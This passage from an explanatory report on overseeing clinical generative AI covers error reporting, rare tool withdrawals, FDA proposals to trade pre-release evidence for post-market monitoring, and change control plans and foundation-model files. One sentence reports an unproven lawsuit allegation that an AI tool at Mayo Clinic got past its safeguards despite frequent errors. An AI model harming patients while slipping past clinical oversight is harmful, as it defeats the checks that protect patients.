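Reporting of AI errors outside individual hospitals is only beginning. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors and near misses in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Before that, healthcare had no central mechanism for tracking them.

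Documented changes and withdrawals are rare. In one of the clearest examples of a change prompted by use, Penda Health in Kenya adjusted its language tool's alert threshold after the tool raised too many red alerts. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* describes decisions made for other reasons. Mahaska Health in Iowa, for instance, stopped pursuing AI pilots that were unproven in clinical work or that its records supplier was likely to duplicate. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* reports a lawsuit in which a former Mayo Clinic leader alleges that an AI tool there got past its safeguards despite being wrong 67% of the time. The allegation is unproven, and the tool may not have been a language model.

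No health system appears to have published an account of withdrawing a clinical language tool because it was unsafe. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because many hospitals may be unable to connect an injury to a tool.

### Accepting less evidence before release

In a discussion paper, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if stronger monitoring followed. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, though it has an interest because it helps makers bring such devices to market. It argues that a pre-release study tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues as the model changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

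The argument is strongest for rare harms. A trial would need 255,000 letters to show that a tool halves delays in dangerous conditions, as calculated above. Makers are unlikely to run a trial that large before release, but 70 services that each receive 300 letters a month would process about that many in a year. They would still need a comparison group to tell whether the tool had changed the number of delays.

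Waiting for evidence can also harm patients. Suppose a good triage tool would prevent ten late diagnoses a year at each of 50 services. A two-year study before release would mean 1,000 late diagnoses that the tool could have prevented. But if the tool is bad and causes ten extra late diagnoses a year at each service, releasing it early causes 500 for every year it stays in use. If the services would withdraw a bad tool within a year, early release is better on average as long as the tool has more than a one in three chance of being good. If withdrawal would take four years, that chance has to exceed two in three.

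The trade therefore depends on how quickly hospitals can detect and withdraw a bad tool, and there are good reasons to expect delays. In ordinary care, patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually can't tell that an AI tool was involved, as Joyce and colleagues explain. Staff may not know either, so they may not report an event or may blame something else. Joyce and colleagues also found that there are no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI, and that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks.

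It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is asking how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. The technology trade group CTA acknowledges that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative tools or how. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association wants oversight to focus on higher-risk devices and has asked FDA to address the infrastructure and resources that hospitals lack. Kellie Owens of New York University told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but that in Owens's experience "that's not always happening".

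FDA's existing guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows this kind of trade, letting data collected after sale resolve some questions about effectiveness. In practice, Lenz writes, the agency has been "reluctant to adopt this trade-off". The TEMPO pilot, which waives prior authorisation, is a limited exception. Lenz also notes a gap in the current quality rules, which require makers to verify a released device again after a design change, because a generative device could drift without such a change.

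For a referral tool, it makes sense to leave a question until after release if it can be answered quickly and safely by monitoring, such as how many false alarms the tool raises or how much time it saves. It makes little sense to wait to measure sensitivity to emergencies, because the maker can test that on old referral letters before release, at modest cost and without exposing any patient to risk.

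### Change control plans and foundation-model files

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. A plan for the referral tool might allow a move to a newer version of the same foundation model, provided it misses no more of 300 dangerous letters than the old version and raises no more false alarms.

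These plans suit changes that a maker can predict. Hall Render points out that generative products may change in ways that are hard to specify in advance, and the foundation-model company may make changes the product maker did not plan. FDA is considering a range of controls, from a record in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect. It is also asking how makers should detect updates to the foundation model, for example through contracts or technical controls.

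A second proposal would give FDA more information about foundation models. Model developers could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file, and with their permission, product makers could refer to it in their applications. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared the developer to a maker of gel capsules, which can tell FDA what is in the capsule without giving its recipe to the drug company. According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each product maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

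| What a hospital wants to know | From a change control plan | From a foundation-model file |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes the maker can make without asking FDA | Yes, if the maker shares the plan | No |
| How the maker will test those changes | Yes, if the maker shares the plan | No |
| Where the foundation model tends to fail | Usually not | FDA may learn this, but the hospital would not |
| Whether the model changed last night | No | No, though the developer may promise FDA that it will announce updates |
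| Whether the new version works on the hospital's own letters | No | No |

Developers may decide not to file at all. In its question about the files, FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics suggests that developers could publish such information in model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. Model cards would be more useful to hospitals than a confidential file, because hospitals could read them before buying.
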